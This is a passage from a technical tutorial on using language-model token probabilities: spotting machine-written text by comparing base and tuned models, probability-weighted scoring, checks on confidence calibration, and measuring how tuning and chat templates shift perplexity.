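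Perplexity alone confuses predictable authors with predictable subjects. A contract or a weather report is easy to predict whoever writes it. Comparing two models on the same text helps with this:

$$\frac{1}{N} \left[ \log P_{\text{tuned}}(w_1, \dots, w_N) - \log P_{\text{base}}(w_1, \dots, w_N) \right]$$

The base model stands in for human writers, and the tuned model for the machine suspected of writing the text. An easy subject raises the log-probability under both models, so its effect largely cancels in the log-ratio. If the two models matched the two sources exactly, the total log-ratio would be the best possible evidence for deciding which source wrote the text.

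Real models don't match the sources that well. The detector rarely has the prompt that produced the text, and the prompt can change the tuned model's probabilities a lot. Someone may also have edited the text. Some base models, such as Olmo 3's, have trained on a lot of machine-written text, which makes them weaker stand-ins for human writers than earlier base models were.

Sui's results don't give a detection rate, and literary fiction is much less predictable than most human writing. The important number is how often the detector flags human text of the kind you want to check. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. It flags 45 machine-written essays and about 10 human ones, so roughly one in six flagged essays is human-written. Famous speeches and other passages that appear many times in the training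 data need separate treatment because a model may predict them almost perfectly.

### Grading with score tokens

A tuned model can grade a text by writing a number, but the number alone throws information away. If the model gives scores of 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, it will usually print 8. It will also usually print 8 if the probabilities are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The average score separates the two texts:

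$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_s s \, P(s)}{\sum_s P(s)}$$

This gives 7.8 for the first text and 8.3 for the second. The denominator rescales the probabilities, so the earlier warning about probability outside the options applies here too. A scale from 1 to 9 is safer than 1 to 10 because in some tokenisers "10" begins with the token "1".

The grading model should be a tuned one, since it has to follow the grading instructions, and it should give the score without reasoning first. If it does reason first, averaging the scores from several samples works better than weighting each possible score by its token probability. Even without reasoning, tuned models are often so confident that the probability-weighted average barely differs from the printed score.

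A high-probability classification can still be wrong. For a tutorial, OpenAI asked gpt-4o whether an article about Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer various questions. The article only partly covered two of them, and gpt-4o answered "False" to one with a probability of 0.991 and "True" to the other with a probability of 0.996. The tutorial notes that these probabilities measure certainty in the classification and don't show whether it is correct.

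People often use such probabilities to decide which cases a program can handle alone and which need a human. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this use with two typed decision models, Laya and Jev, which return a probability for each option that the caller supplies. Unlike ordinary chat models, they were trained with calibration as a goal. Brom used labelled examples to look for a confidence threshold above which the model should reach a target accuracy. When he relied on the measured accuracy without adjustment, the model missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations.

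This happens partly because accuracy on a small sample is uncertain. If 95 of 100 accepted answers are right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and picking the threshold that looks best makes the estimate too high. Learn then Test, a statistical method that requires a safety margin, met the accuracy target in all 190 evaluations. However, it depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. A threshold set for Jev in English met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language settings, and ordinary typing errors also caused thresholds set on clean text to miss their targets.

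The confidences still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96. Models trained for calibration need this much checking, so a chat model's score tokens need at least as much.

### Comparing base and tuned versions

For many of these uses, the most informative check is to score identical text with a model's base and tuned versions. Three measurements separate the effect of training from that of the chat template. Suppose that the average log-probability per token of a news article is as follows:

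| Model and format | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base, plain text | −2.30 | 10.0 |
| Tuned, plain text | −2.70 | 14.9 |
| Tuned, inside the chat template | −2.85 | 17.3 |

Training accounts for 0.40 nats of the difference and the template for another 0.15. The average should cover only the article's own tokens, tokenised the same way each time. Developers usually exclude user messages from the SFT loss, so the article is better placed in the assistant's turn when the question is what the model would write. Adding the template to the base model's input is less useful, because that model may never have trained on the template's special tokens.

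For each common question, the table below lists a model to use, a quantity to read and a check to run. For correctness and the spread of opinions, the choice of model is based on the calibration tests and survey comparisons covered earlier.

| Question | Suitable model | Quantity to compute | Check to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How predictable is this text, compared with ordinary writing? | Base | Average log-probability per token, or perplexity | Score the tuned version on identical text, with and without the chat template |
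| Which of two sentences is more grammatical? | Base | Difference in total log-probability | Use many matched pairs and see whether the tuned version ranks them the same way |
| Did a particular model write this text? | The suspected tuned model and its base version | Difference in average log-probability per token | Measure false alarms on human text of the same kind |
| How often will this assistant give a certain answer? | The tuned model, with its real prompt and settings | Total probability of all wordings, including the stop token | Compare with the frequency in repeated samples |
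| Which of several options does the model favour? | Tuned with lettered options, or base with worked examples | Probability of each option and the total left over | Reorder the options and compare the leftover with the gap between the top two |
| How likely is this answer to be correct? | Whichever version is better calibrated on similar questions | Probability of the answer, after recalibration if necessary | Measure ECE and AUROC on new questions with known answers |
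| How do opinions divide in a population? | Base, or a model trained on survey answers | Rescaled probabilities of the options | Compare with a real survey of that population |
| How good is this piece of work? | Tuned, without reasoning before the score | Average score, weighted by probability | Compare with human grades and check the probability outside the scale |
| What did tuning change? | Base and tuned versions of one model | Log-ratio of each token's two probabilities | Repeat with and without the chat template |
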